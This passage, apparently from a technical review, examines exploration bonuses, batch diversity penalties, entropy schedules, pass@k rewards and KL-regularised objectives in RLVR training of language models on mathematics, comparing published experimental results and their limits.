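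One correction, the mean baseline, subtracts the average bonus of the other rollouts in the batch, so an answer gets a positive signal only if it has been rarer in training than the others. This can still encourage an old answer. For example, an answer seen 100 times gets a positive signal if the other seven rollouts all give an answer seen 400 times. A second correction, the constant baseline, avoids this by subtracting a fixed number $b_0$. With $b_0 = 0.5$, answers seen fewer than four times get a positive signal and answers seen more than four times get a negative one.

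For the easier dataset, they set $b_0$ to 1, so no answer can receive a positive signal and the "bonus" is a penalty that grows with repetition. They also switch the signal off when every rollout in the batch is correct, because it would otherwise push the policy away from a correct answer just because that answer has appeared before.

Subtracting a constant from every rollout's score does not change the policy-gradient update on average, but it matters in a small sample. This is because a positive score shifts probability towards the sampled answers, while a negative score shifts it towards unsampled ones.

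#### Why counting answers might be enough

Song and colleagues also analysed a bandit problem with many reasoning traces and few final answers. In the worst case, knowing that traces fall into groups by answer doesn't help the learner. If only one trace in a thousand gives the correct answer, it may still need on the order of a thousand attempts to find that answer.

The bound on the expected number of attempts falls if learning about one trace teaches the model about others that lead to the same answer. For example, if seeing one trace to each wrong answer let the model rule out nine tenths of all traces, the bound would fall from 1,000 to 100. The case for counting answers therefore depends on how well a language model generalises between solutions, which the theorem assumes without proving.

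### Comparing answers within a batch

The batch penalty for rollout $i$ is

$$b_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}\{a_i = a_j\}$$

This penalty is the number of other rollouts in the batch with the same final answer, divided by the batch size $n$. Answers from earlier passes don't affect it. Song and colleagues also tried the positive version, a bonus of 1 for each answer that appeared only once in the batch, but it brought no meaningful improvement.

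Suppose all eight rollouts on a question are wrong. Five give 12, two give 15 and one gives 20. Over all of training, the model has given 12 and 20 a hundred times each but 15 only four times. The signals before weighting are as follows:

| Answer | In this batch | In training | Plain historical bonus | With mean baseline | With constant baseline of 0.5 | Batch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
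| 12 | 5 | 100 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| 15 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 20 | 1 | 100 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.40 | 0 |

All the historical versions favour 15, the answer seen least often in training, while the batch penalty favours 20, an old wrong answer that appears only once in this batch.

On a question the model can learn to solve, the penalty barely interferes with the reward. If seven rollouts are correct and one is wrong, each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. At the larger weight of 0.2, the penalty lowers 0.38 to 0.23, which still favors the correct answer by a wide margin. A penalty kept until the end of training therefore counts as a persistent diversity objective mainly on questions the model can't reliably solve. The penalty also doesn't reward different methods. If one rollout solves the integral by substitution and another by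 parts, the program counts them as repeats because they reach the same answer.

### What the experiments found

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, each on the MATH dataset's 7,500 training questions and on 3,840 questions from the DAPO dataset. Their main plots show Llama on MATH and Qwen on DAPO. They ran each setting with three random seeds and tested the models on competition mathematics.

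The plain historical bonus helped GRPO solve more training questions in every setting, but it did not reliably improve test scores. With Qwen on DAPO, final pass@1 was 39.2% with the bonus and 39.9% without it. The constant-baseline version solved slightly fewer training questions than the plain bonus but still more than GRPO alone, and it raised final pass@1 for Qwen on DAPO to 41.9%. The batch penalty solved fewer training questions than the constant-baseline version and found fewer different answers to them, but at the end of training it had the highest average pass@32 in three of the four settings. The historical bonus with the mean baseline had the highest in the fourth, Qwen on DAPO.

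| Final pass@32 (%), mean ± standard deviation | Llama, MATH | Llama, DAPO | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.5 ± 1.7 | 36.2 ± 3.4 | 59.3 ± 0.6 | 58.0 ± 1.3 |
| Plain historical bonus | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 38.8 ± 0.6 | 58.2 ± 0.8 | 58.0 ± 0.8 |
| Historical bonus, mean baseline | 41.4 ± 0.4 | 37.2 ± 1.2 | 58.6 ± 0.5 | 60.3 ± 0.7 |
| Historical bonus, constant baseline | 41.7 ± 0.7 | 39.3 ± 0.6 | 57.8 ± 0.7 | 58.9 ± 0.6 |
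| Batch penalty | 42.6 ± 1.1 | 41.0 ± 0.9 | 61.0 ± 0.1 | 59.4 ± 1.0 |

Several of these differences are small. For Llama on MATH, the batch penalty matches the plain historical bonus, and for Qwen on DAPO, the batch penalty's range overlaps with GRPO's. The batch penalty has its clearest lead for Qwen on MATH, where all three historical versions score below GRPO.

None of the methods stopped pass@32 from declining over a long run. With Qwen on DAPO, it fell from 62.7% at the best checkpoint to 58.0% at the last under GRPO, from 64.2% to 58.9% with the constant-baseline bonus, and from 63.1% to 59.4% with the batch penalty. The constant-baseline version had the highest peak but lost slightly more than GRPO.

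Song and colleagues also measured the variety of the rollouts directly, using two seeds. The entropies are per-token averages from Qwen at step 400 of training on DAPO.

| Mean, with standard deviation in brackets | GRPO | Historical, constant baseline | Batch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers in 8, solved questions | 2.279 (0.018) | 2.272 (0.020) | 2.284 (0.057) |
| Different answers in 8, unsolved questions | 4.805 (0.075) | 4.855 (0.084) | 5.390 (0.102) |
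| Entropy of correct rollouts | 0.080 (0.01) | 0.084 (0.01) | 0.086 (0.01) |
| Entropy of incorrect rollouts | 0.096 (0.04) | 0.103 (0.03) | 0.153 (0.07) |

The batch penalty increased the number of different answers per batch by about half an answer on unsolved questions and had no measurable effect on solved ones. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the penalty matters only where the reward provides no training signal. The historical bonus did not clearly increase variety within a batch, since its count of different answers on unsolved questions lies within the spread of GRPO's.

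The entropies are much weaker evidence. The batch penalty's average entropy on incorrect rollouts is more than 50% higher than GRPO's, but the spreads overlap heavily, and two seeds are too few to estimate the spread well. On correct rollouts, the three methods have nearly the same entropy, so most of the added variety seems to be in what the model tries when it doesn't know the answer. That can still raise pass@32, because more varied guesses are more likely to include a correct one.

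### How each kind of exploration can fail

Song and colleagues give a counterexample for each method. A historical explorer can repeat one answer throughout a batch, as long as it chooses the answer it has given least often so far. Suppose a question has eight plausible answers and the model makes eight passes of eight rollouts. It could give the first answer eight times in the first pass, the second eight times in the next, and so on, or give all eight answers once in every pass. If the program updates its counts after each rollout, both schedules earn a total bonus of about 40. If it updates them only between passes, the repetitive schedule earns 64 and the varied one still earns about 40.

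Once the bonus has faded, it does not prevent the policy from settling on one answer. Song and colleagues point out that in reinforcement-learning theory, exploration is usually meant to end this way, with a deterministic policy that always takes the best action.

An agent can earn a high total bonus without searching usefully. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves that in one small decision problem lasting at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises a count-based bonus skips an initial inspection. The total bonus depends only on how often each kind of observation occurs, regardless of what the agent might learn from it.

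A batch explorer fails in the opposite way. If a question has 40 plausible answers, a model can give the same eight different answers in every pass and receive no batch penalty. It then never tries the other 32, even if one of them is correct.

Song and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of exploration help each other in practice, because searching more widely over training gives each batch more answers to draw on, and variety within batches keeps the search from narrowing too early. The final scores with Llama support this, since both methods raised pass@32 above GRPO's. However, the batch counts give little support to the claim that historical exploration increases variety within a batch. The results tables also include no run that uses both incentives, so they don't test whether the benefits add up.

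### Extensions from 2026

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, extended the historical side by penalising recurring mistakes. Their method, MEDS, stores a numerical summary of the model's internal state as it begins each wrong final answer, then groups similar summaries into clusters. A new rollout that falls into a cluster of size $|C|$ loses

$$\min\{\alpha\log(|C|+1),\ \beta\}$$

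from its reward. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the penalty reaches its limit at seven similar errors, so a mistake the model has made 700 times costs no more than one it has made seven times.

Liu and colleagues added this penalty to DAPO and tested three models on five mathematics benchmarks. For an 8-billion-parameter model, average pass@1 rose from 63.1% with DAPO alone to 66.7%, and pass@128 rose from 80.2% to 84.6%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only about one point each. These results suggest that a historical penalty can also improve pass@k at large k, at least when it applies only to errors. Liu and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs, and their baselines do not include Song and colleagues' bonus.

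Punjwani and Goldblum had less success when they added a novelty bonus directly to DAPO. Their bonus is also historical, because a small network learns throughout training to predict the output of a fixed random network from the model's activations, and its errors are largest for unfamiliar rollouts. The bonus made wording and answers more diverse but slightly lowered mathematics scores. It also lowered general benchmark results below the base model's, a decline the mathematics reward could not measure. They therefore gave the bonus to a separate explorer model and trained a student on selected correct solutions from the explorer.

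Researchers have rewarded differences within a batch mainly when training without correct answers to check against. Test-time reinforcement learning rewards the most common answer in the group, which directly encourages collapse. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a bonus that shrinks as an answer's share of the group grows. Replacing the bonus formula with either of two other measures of rarity made little difference to performance.

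Where the bonus enters the calculation can matter more. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) studied a bonus for rare answers added either before or after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For policies with one leading answer, they calculated that a bonus added before the division prevents collapse if its weight exceeds $1/\log(G-1)$, where $G$ is the group size, or about 0.37 for a group of 16. A bonus added after the division needs a weight two to three times as large.

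In the batch of eight wrong answers, the signal depends heavily on whether the penalty is added before or after the division. Song and colleagues add it after, so the lone 20 gets a signal of zero and the five 12s get −0.05 at a weight of 0.1. If they added it to the reward before normalising, the lone 20 would get about +1.68, almost as much as a correct answer gets when two rollouts in eight are correct. The weight would then make practically no difference, because the division rescales the gaps between answers.

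When Hwang and Hwang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 without labels, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse and raised pass@32 but lowered pass@1. Song and colleagues' batch penalty did not lower pass@1, perhaps because their reward was based on the correct answer and could keep the policy producing it.

### Beyond single answers to mathematics questions

Song and colleagues tested models of seven and eight billion parameters on questions with one checkable answer. They acknowledge that their methods need a domain where a program can verify answers and the number of possible answers is manageable. An essay has no final answer to count, and neither does a proof when the aim is to find different arguments for the same theorem.

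Counting final answers can also miss the loss of variety among correct solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) used tasks in which a program can recognise several distinct solutions. After eight passes of training, the number of distinct correct solutions found in eight attempts, not counting the first, fell by 98% to 99% for a model with half a billion parameters and by 42% to 72% for larger ones. It fell even in cases where the chance of finding at least one solution had risen.

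*Count Counts* (2025) applies the count to whole reasoning trajectories instead of answers. Because trajectories rarely repeat exactly, it trains a small additional network to estimate how familiar each one is. This can in principle distinguish two methods that reach the same answer, but the distinction depends on which trajectories the network treats as similar.

Song and colleagues also tested only single-turn tasks, and they expect exploration to matter more when a model acts over several turns. In that setting, though, plain GRPO may not cause the loss at large k that they designed their bonuses to prevent. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for documents. On 100 questions where one search depended on the result of another, the base model solved 77 in at least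 one of 64 attempts, and the model trained with plain GRPO solved 81, a difference of only four questions.

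## What remains after an exploration bonus is removed

A transient exploration bonus does not affect the finished model if a single policy earns the most task reward and training finds it. Once the developer removes the bonus, training optimizes only the task reward, so it ends at that policy whether or not there was ever a bonus. The bonus may still have shortened the search.

A transient exploration bonus could still affect the policy after it is removed. It would have no lasting effect if the final objective omitted the bonus and had a single best policy, and if training reached that policy. The first condition holds by definition, but a reasoning task often has many equally good policies, and training usually stops before it reaches any of them. Whether the effect lasts therefore depends on how the policy changes after the bonus is removed.

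### Many best policies, and training that stops early

When several answers earn full reward, the task reward does not determine how the policy divides its attempts among them. The split in the finished model then depends on the policy's state when the bonus ended.

In the integral example, training on the task reward alone took the base model from using substitution 30% of the time and integration by parts 10% of the time to 95% and 4%. Suppose instead that a bonus first brings both methods to 20%, and the developer then removes it. Under the expected update, both methods then gain equally, reaching 49.5% each. The two runs end with the same objective and success rate but very different policies.

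A KL penalty repairs this part of the argument by leaving only one best policy. The penalty would pull an even split back towards the reference model's three-to-one ratio, and the bonus's remaining effect would disappear given enough training. That could take a very long time, because a penalty with a weight of 0.001 changes the logarithm of the ratio at a rate of only about 0.0005. In the same units, the reward's pull on the base model began at 0.12.

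Training can also stop early when there is only one best policy. Take the earlier example in which one strategy solves three problems out of four and the other only the fourth, so that a pass@8 reward favours a 54% share for the first. After a switch from pass@8 to the ordinary reward, the simplified gradient model gives the first strategy's share $s$ the rate of change

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = s^2(1-s)^2.$$

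The stronger strategy's share of attempts takes about 13 units of time to rise from 54% to 90%, and another 95 units to reach 99%. Progress slows because the policy gets less evidence against the weaker strategy as it tries that strategy less often. If training stops after 13 units, the model still uses the weaker strategy in one attempt out of ten.

### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement-learning theory does describe an added reward that leaves the best policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards to guide it towards a goal. An agent may learn to collect the extra rewards without ever reaching the goal. To prevent this, they assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and reward only changes in potential:

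$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Over a whole episode, the intermediate terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, the discounted total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's score therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policies stay the same.

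For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Suppose a developer assigns a potential of 0.5 to any partial solution that has begun integration by parts and zero to everything else, with $\gamma = 1$. The model gains 0.5 when it begins integrating by parts and loses 0.5 when it finishes the solution. GRPO gives one advantage to a whole rollout, so the two amounts cancel and have no effect.

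An ordinary novelty bonus does not cancel out in this way. Under a count-based bonus, the rarer of two correct answers earns a higher total. The bonus also changes as the counts grow, whereas the potential is a fixed function of the state. Ng and colleagues proved that their form is necessary as well as sufficient. For any other added reward that depends only on the states and the action taken, there is some task in which adding it changes the best policy.

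Under this guarantee, a shaping reward can stay in place permanently without changing which policies are best, but the guarantee doesn't cover which of those policies a training run will find. If every way of dividing probability between two correct answers is equally good, shaping keeps them equally good but may still affect which division the run reaches.

### Whether an even split lasts

An even split between correct answers is unstable while the policy still makes mistakes. By the earlier derivation, two equally likely answers stay equal, but if one gets slightly ahead, the logarithm of their ratio grows at a relative rate of $V(1-V)/2$, where $V$ is the success rate. The odds of a correct answer, $V/(1-V)$, grow at three times that relative rate, so a small imbalance grows as the cube root of those odds.

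| Substitution / parts / wrong when the bonus ends (%) | The same policy at 99% success (%) |
|---|---|
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 49.5 / 49.5 / 1 |
| 21 / 19 / 60 | 62 / 37 / 1 |
| 47 / 43 / 10 | 54 / 45 / 1 |

The last two rows start with nearly the same ratio between the correct answers. The imbalance grows less in the last row because the developer removes the bonus when the policy is already right 90% of the time. In practice, random sampling almost always breaks an exactly even split. The imbalance also keeps growing after the policy reaches 99% accuracy, and the logarithm of the ratio roughly doubles again by 99.9%.

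*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem about the long-run result of training a policy that chooses among any number of equally good answers and one bad one. With small enough updates and no KL penalty, the probability of a single good answer approaches 1, both under a simplified GRPO and under REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The theorem describes unlimited training and gives no timescale. In GRPO, the final stage should be very slow, because a group in which every rollout is correct produces no update.

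Under REINFORCE, variety can keep falling even after the policy stops making mistakes. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, treat planning as finding a path through a network of nodes. Their reward is 1 for a valid path and 0 for an invalid one, with no baseline subtracted. They assume the policy no longer chooses invalid steps and measure how far its choices are from an even split over the valid ones. Without a KL penalty, the expected distance never shrinks from one update to the next.

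Sampling causes this loss of variety. Without a baseline, every correct path that the model samples becomes more likely, even if all the alternatives are also correct. These changes cancel on average, but in any single update one path gains by chance. The paths that become rarer are then sampled less often, so they have fewer chances to recover. The proof does not depend on where the policy's variety came from, so it also applies to variety gained under a bonus.

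Wang, Shen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to find paths in a network of 100 nodes. They sampled 100 attempts for each pair of start and end nodes and counted the distinct correct paths. Training accuracy reached 100% and stayed there, while the number of distinct paths kept falling until the model gave only one for each pair. Accuracy on new pairs also declined late in training. A KL penalty preserved more variety but limited training accuracy.

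GRPO's baseline would stop this particular drift once every rollout on every question was correct. But real training sets usually contain questions that the policy solves only sometimes, and Song and colleagues found that narrowing on some questions spreads to others. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also reports that correct solutions which become reachable partway through RLVR can disappear again with further training, which is a reason to doubt that gains made midway will last.

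### Lowering an entropy target over a long run

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared schedules directly in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*. Their method, Entrocraft, controls entropy by discarding rollouts and doesn't change the reward. When entropy falls below a target range, Entrocraft drops the rollouts with positive advantage and trains only on the rest, which makes the policy less certain. When entropy rises above the range, it drops the rollouts with negative advantage.

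Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, with up to 400,000 training samples, under three schedules. One held the entropy target at 0.5 throughout. The other two lowered the target range from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, one linearly and one along a cosine curve. With the fixed target, entropy began to swing sharply after about 200,000 samples and accuracy fell. They attribute this to the shortage of wrong answers late in training, which leaves very few rollouts for the updates that raise entropy. Under both declining schedules, training stayed stable and the model kept improving to the end, with slightly better results from the linear schedule.

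The scores below are accuracies on AIME-25, a set of 30 competition problems, averaged over 32 answers to each problem. The Entrocraft row is for the linear schedule. Li and colleagues show the results for the fixed and cosine schedules only as curves.

| AIME-25 average accuracy (%) | 100,000 samples | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 9.9 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 9.6 | 12.3 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
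| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 10.9 | 12.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| GRPO with Entrocraft | 13.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 16.2 |

Entrocraft kept improving after the first 100,000 samples, while plain GRPO stopped. However, Clip-Cov reached 15.0% without any entropy schedule, so the schedule may account for little of Entrocraft's lead over GRPO. The declining schedules also end at a much lower entropy than the fixed one, and no run held a target of 0.1–0.2 from the start, so their advantage could come from either the gradual decline or the lower final level.

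The experiment cannot show what remains after an incentive for variety is removed, because Entrocraft's final entropy target was above zero and, like Skywork's controller, it was still enforcing a minimum entropy when training stopped. The experiment does show that accuracy can keep rising as a developer lowers the entropy target. The long-run scores do not include pass@32, so they don't separately measure variety late in training.

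The abstract says that Entrocraft raises pass@k by 50% over the baseline, and the introduction specifies pass@32 on AIME-25. The published tables do not contain that gain. They report these results from the shorter experiments:

| AIME-25 pass@32 (%) | Baseline | With Entrocraft | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, GRPO | 40.0 | 46.7 | 17% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, GSPO (a variant of GRPO) | 33.3 | 40.0 | 20% |
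| Qwen3, 8 billion, GRPO | 43.3 | 46.7 | 8% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, GRPO | 40.0 | 53.3 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, GRPO | 16.7 | 26.7 | 60% |

For the main model, the gain is two more problems out of 30. The Llama gain exceeds 50%, but it comes from only three more problems. The main model's average accuracy on AIME-25 with GRPO and Entrocraft also differs between tables, at 15.1% in one and 16.5% in another. The data support a modest improvement in pass@32 across several models, and 17% is a fairer figure than 50% for the model used in most of the experiments.

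### Switching from pass@k to pass@1

A developer can withdraw a pass@k reward's encouragement of variety by lowering k to 1. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, tried this with a reward that depends on how the rest of the group performs. If $c$ of $n$ rollouts are correct, each correct one earns

$$\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{\binom{n-c}{k-1}}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}$$

and each wrong one earns nothing. The second fraction is the probability that $k-1$ other rollouts, drawn at random from the group, would all be wrong. A correct rollout therefore earns most when the others would have failed without it.

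With 16 rollouts and k = 8, a single correct rollout receives a reward of 0.5. If four rollouts are correct, each receives 0.06, and if eight are correct, each receives only 0.0006. At k = 1, every correct rollout receives 1/16, or about 0.06, however many others succeed. A pass@8 reward therefore provides almost no incentive to produce more correct answers once the policy solves a problem half the time. Lowering k to 1 restores that incentive, along with the advantage that more common correct answers have over rarer ones.

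Walder and Karkhanis trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset. They optimized pass@8 for the first 1,500 steps, or two epochs, and pass@1 after that. The final model had a higher pass@k than a model trained on pass@1 throughout, at every k they tested above 1, up to 16, and its pass@1 was no lower.

Walder and Karkhanis measured pass@k after the switch and found that some benefit of the earlier reward remained. Since average pass@1 was about the same in both models, the higher pass@k means that the successes were spread over more problems. It does not show whether the model used more methods on any one problem. They also found that a larger k gave higher entropy, but only in runs with a constant k. They report no entropy for the run that switched, so it's unclear how much of the additional randomness survived.

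Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, also trained with a pass@k reward first and then with the ordinary reward. They emphasise that the second stage raised pass@1. This supports using pass@k for search, since the first stage gave the second a better starting point. But pass@1 can rise whether the model keeps several methods or settles on one, so the gain does not measure how varied the model's methods remained after the switch.

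### Solutions the model can complete but no longer starts

A model may stop giving a kind of solution because it has lost the ability to carry it out or because it has lost the inclination to begin it. The difference matters for a removed bonus. Even if training on the task reward erases a varied pattern of answers, the model might keep the skills it acquired while the bonus was in force. (A learned tendency to seek novelty would be a further kind of trace.)

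Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separated what a model can do from what it tends to do in ordinary RLVR, without an exploration bonus. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 are solutions. A program can list every solution, so the researchers knew which ones a model was missing. They grouped solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation, which is "4 ×" for both solutions above.

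The main experiment used PPO, another policy-gradient method, to train a 3-billion-parameter model, which generated 320 answers to each of 150 new puzzles. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the average share of all possible solutions that the model found fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The share also fell, from 56.4% to 28.6%, on the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both steps, so the decline cannot be entirely due to harder puzzles that the model stopped solving.

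The researchers then supplied only an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and left the rest of the solution to the model. At step 275, the model completed a solution with the supplied opening in 21.2% of attempts, compared with 1.8% when it had to choose the opening itself. At step 50, it had completed solutions from the same kinds of openings in only 11.3% of attempts. Training had made the model better at finishing these solutions, although it started fewer of them on its own.

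The clearest cases are 28 openings that led to a solution at step 50 but never in the 320 free attempts at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these openings, the step-275 model completed a solution 52.9% of the time and the step-50 model 47.5%. Given the uncertainty, the ability to complete them may have fallen slightly or risen, but it had clearly not vanished. These openings were favourable because the step-50 model had already succeeded with them. Across openings in general, the step-275 model failed in most attempts.

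They found further evidence of this when they compared the probabilities that an early and a late version of the model assigned to correct solutions. Tokens up to the first operation had become about 90 times less likely on average, while later tokens had become only about 1.3 times less likely. The drop was also concentrated at the opening in a second series of models, which other developers had trained with GRPO. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which the most likely first token of an answer becomes steadily more likely during training even though it has little to do with correctness.

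A model can become so unlikely to produce a solution that sampling no longer finds it in practice, even if the model can still solve the problem. The model solved 33 puzzles at step 50 that it failed to solve at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts at each. Someone who only sampled answers could easily conclude that it had lost the ability to solve them.

Larger models showed similar behaviour on ordinary mathematics problems, where the researchers had to use the first calculation as a stand-in for the opening. On one question about baking cookies, a 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct answers, while the RLVR-trained version never did so in 64 attempts. When the researchers gave trained models first calculations that only the base model had used, the models reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics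 problems, and 71.3% of the time on the harder MATH-500. Long solutions leave more room for errors after the opening, so the Countdown results may overstate how fully ability survives on harder tasks.

The starting model may also affect how much variety remains. In the pair of 7-billion-parameter models above, the entropy of the first calculation fell from 1.06 in the base model to 0.74 after RLVR. In OLMo 3, an open model trained on example solutions and preference data before RLVR, this entropy fell only from 1.27 to 1.14 during the RLVR stage, while pass@1 rose from 50.8% to 61.3%. This is what one would expect if earlier training has an effect that the task reward does not remove, but it is weak evidence because OLMo 3 also differs from the earlier pair in architecture, data and training methods.

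Zhou and Li never added or removed an exploration bonus, so applying their findings to one is an inference. If a bonus helped a model learn a new method, and later training made the model stop choosing that method, the model might still be able to use it when given the first step. An experiment could test this by removing a bonus, training until the model no longer used the method on its own, and then supplying the first step.

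### Recovering variety from an earlier checkpoint

A developer who has kept an earlier version of the model can recover some of the lost variety without further training. Dang and colleagues averaged the parameters of two checkpoints, or saved versions, of the same model. If $w_0$ is the early checkpoint and $w_t$ the late one, the new parameters are

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}w_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}w_t.$$

Their checkpoints came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions, not from reinforcement learning. As that training went on, pass@1 improved but pass@k at larger k began to fall. The averaged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. Raising the late model's sampling temperature did not match these results, because the extra randomness made individual answers less accurate. When the researchers continued training with GRPO, the averaged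 model needed less data to improve than either an early checkpoint or the final one.

Zhou and Li tried related methods on their reinforcement-learning checkpoints. They compared several ways of restoring variety to the model from step 275, using 64 samples for each of 100 new puzzles.

| Method | Pass@1 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| Model from step 275, unchanged | 27.8% | 11.1% |
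| Prompt asking for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Sampling temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Layers 20–28 blended with those from step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Half the samples from step 50, half from step 275 | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Blending the late layers increased the share of solutions found by a relative 37%. The apparent gain in pass@1 is within the uncertainty, so it is safer to conclude only that accuracy did not fall much, if at all. Dividing the samples between the two checkpoints found the most solutions but greatly reduced pass@1, because the earlier model was much less accurate.

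A supplied opening gives stronger evidence than parameter averaging that the finished model has kept an ability, because it tests that model alone, while averaging adds information from an earlier checkpoint. Averaging is also impossible for anyone who has only the deployed model. A developer who plans to remove a bonus may be able to recover some variety later by saving a checkpoint while the bonus is still active, though neither group tested a checkpoint from such a run.

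## Objectives that keep variety in the final policy

Keeping a diversity term in the objective to the end of training does not guarantee a varied model. The policy that scores best on the objective may itself be repetitive, or it may vary in useless ways, such as rewording one solution. The KL penalty is a good place to start because the optimal policy under it has an exact formula.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

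The formula given earlier for a penalty of weight $\beta$ comes from maximising

$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \beta\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{ref}}}$$

while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total, so $r_i - \beta\ln(p_i/p_i^{\text{ref}})$ must have the same value for every answer. Each probability is therefore proportional to $p_i^{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$, which gives the ratio between any two answers:

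$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{p_1^{\text{ref}}}{p_2^{\text{ref}}}\;e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

Equally rewarded answers keep their ratio from the reference model for any $\beta$, as in the earlier 3:1 example. If the reference model splits its correct answers 9:1 between substitution and integration by parts, so does the best policy, whether $\beta$ is 0.3 or 0.0003. Lowering the penalty moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones but doesn't increase the rarer method's share of the correct answers.

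If the rewards differ even slightly, a small $\beta$ changes the ratio greatly. A gap of 0.1 multiplies it by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, at $\beta = 0.01$ and by about $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.001$. Gaps of this size can easily arise when a developer deducts a little for length or scores answers with a learned reward model. If solutions using integration by parts received a reward of 0.9 because they were longer, the best policy at $\beta = 0.01$ would use the method in about one of every 200,000 correct answers.

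*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. This is true if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. But an answer that comes up once in 200,000 samples would almost certainly not appear in a thousand.

### Whether common settings favour a collapsed policy

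In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025; ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues use a stricter standard that counts a policy as varied only if it gives all high-reward answers high probability. They argue that, by this standard, the usual settings often make a collapsed policy the correct solution to the training problem, even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimization.

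The argument is strongest when rewards vary and $\beta$ is small, since the formula then puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. An entropy bonus has the same weakness. With a weight of 0.01, it favours an even split between equally rewarded answers, but a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer 22,000 times as likely as the other.

When all correct answers earn 1, as in most RLVR, the formula's best policy is just as lopsided among correct answers as the reference model. The objective therefore explains why training fails to add variety among correct answers, but not why it removes variety. Their experiment suggests that something else also narrows the policy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write a random number, either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Under an ordinary KL penalty at several weights, all but one run settled on a single number,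 usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The formula can account for a preference for 1 but not for a run that settles on 2. The chance imbalances described earlier, which grow as training reinforces whatever the policy samples, can explain both outcomes.

The usual KL penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the policy's own answers, while forward KL averages over the reference model's answers. A language model is flexible enough to fit a target with two peaks in either direction, although researchers sometimes blame the direction for lost variety. Textbooks describe reverse KL as settling on one peak and forward KL as covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this holds when the model is too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. With a forward KL penalty, the best policy has probabilities proportional to $p_i^{\text{ref}}/(\Lambda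 - r_i)$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward. Two equally rewarded answers therefore keep the ratio they had in the reference model, as they do under reverse KL.

### Raising the reward for rarer good answers

The ratio formula also shows how to even out the policy. At $\beta = 0.01$, integration by parts would be as likely as substitution if it earned an extra $0.01 \times \ln 9$, or about 0.022. GX-Chen and colleagues based Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) on this idea. It changes the rewards in each batch as follows.

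1. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer, such as a reward of 1.
2. Among the good answers in the batch, the program picks the one that the reference model finds most likely. This is the anchor, $z$.
3. It replaces the reward of every good answer $y$ with $r(z) + \beta\,[\ln p^{\text{ref}}(z) - \ln p^{\text{ref}}(y)]$.
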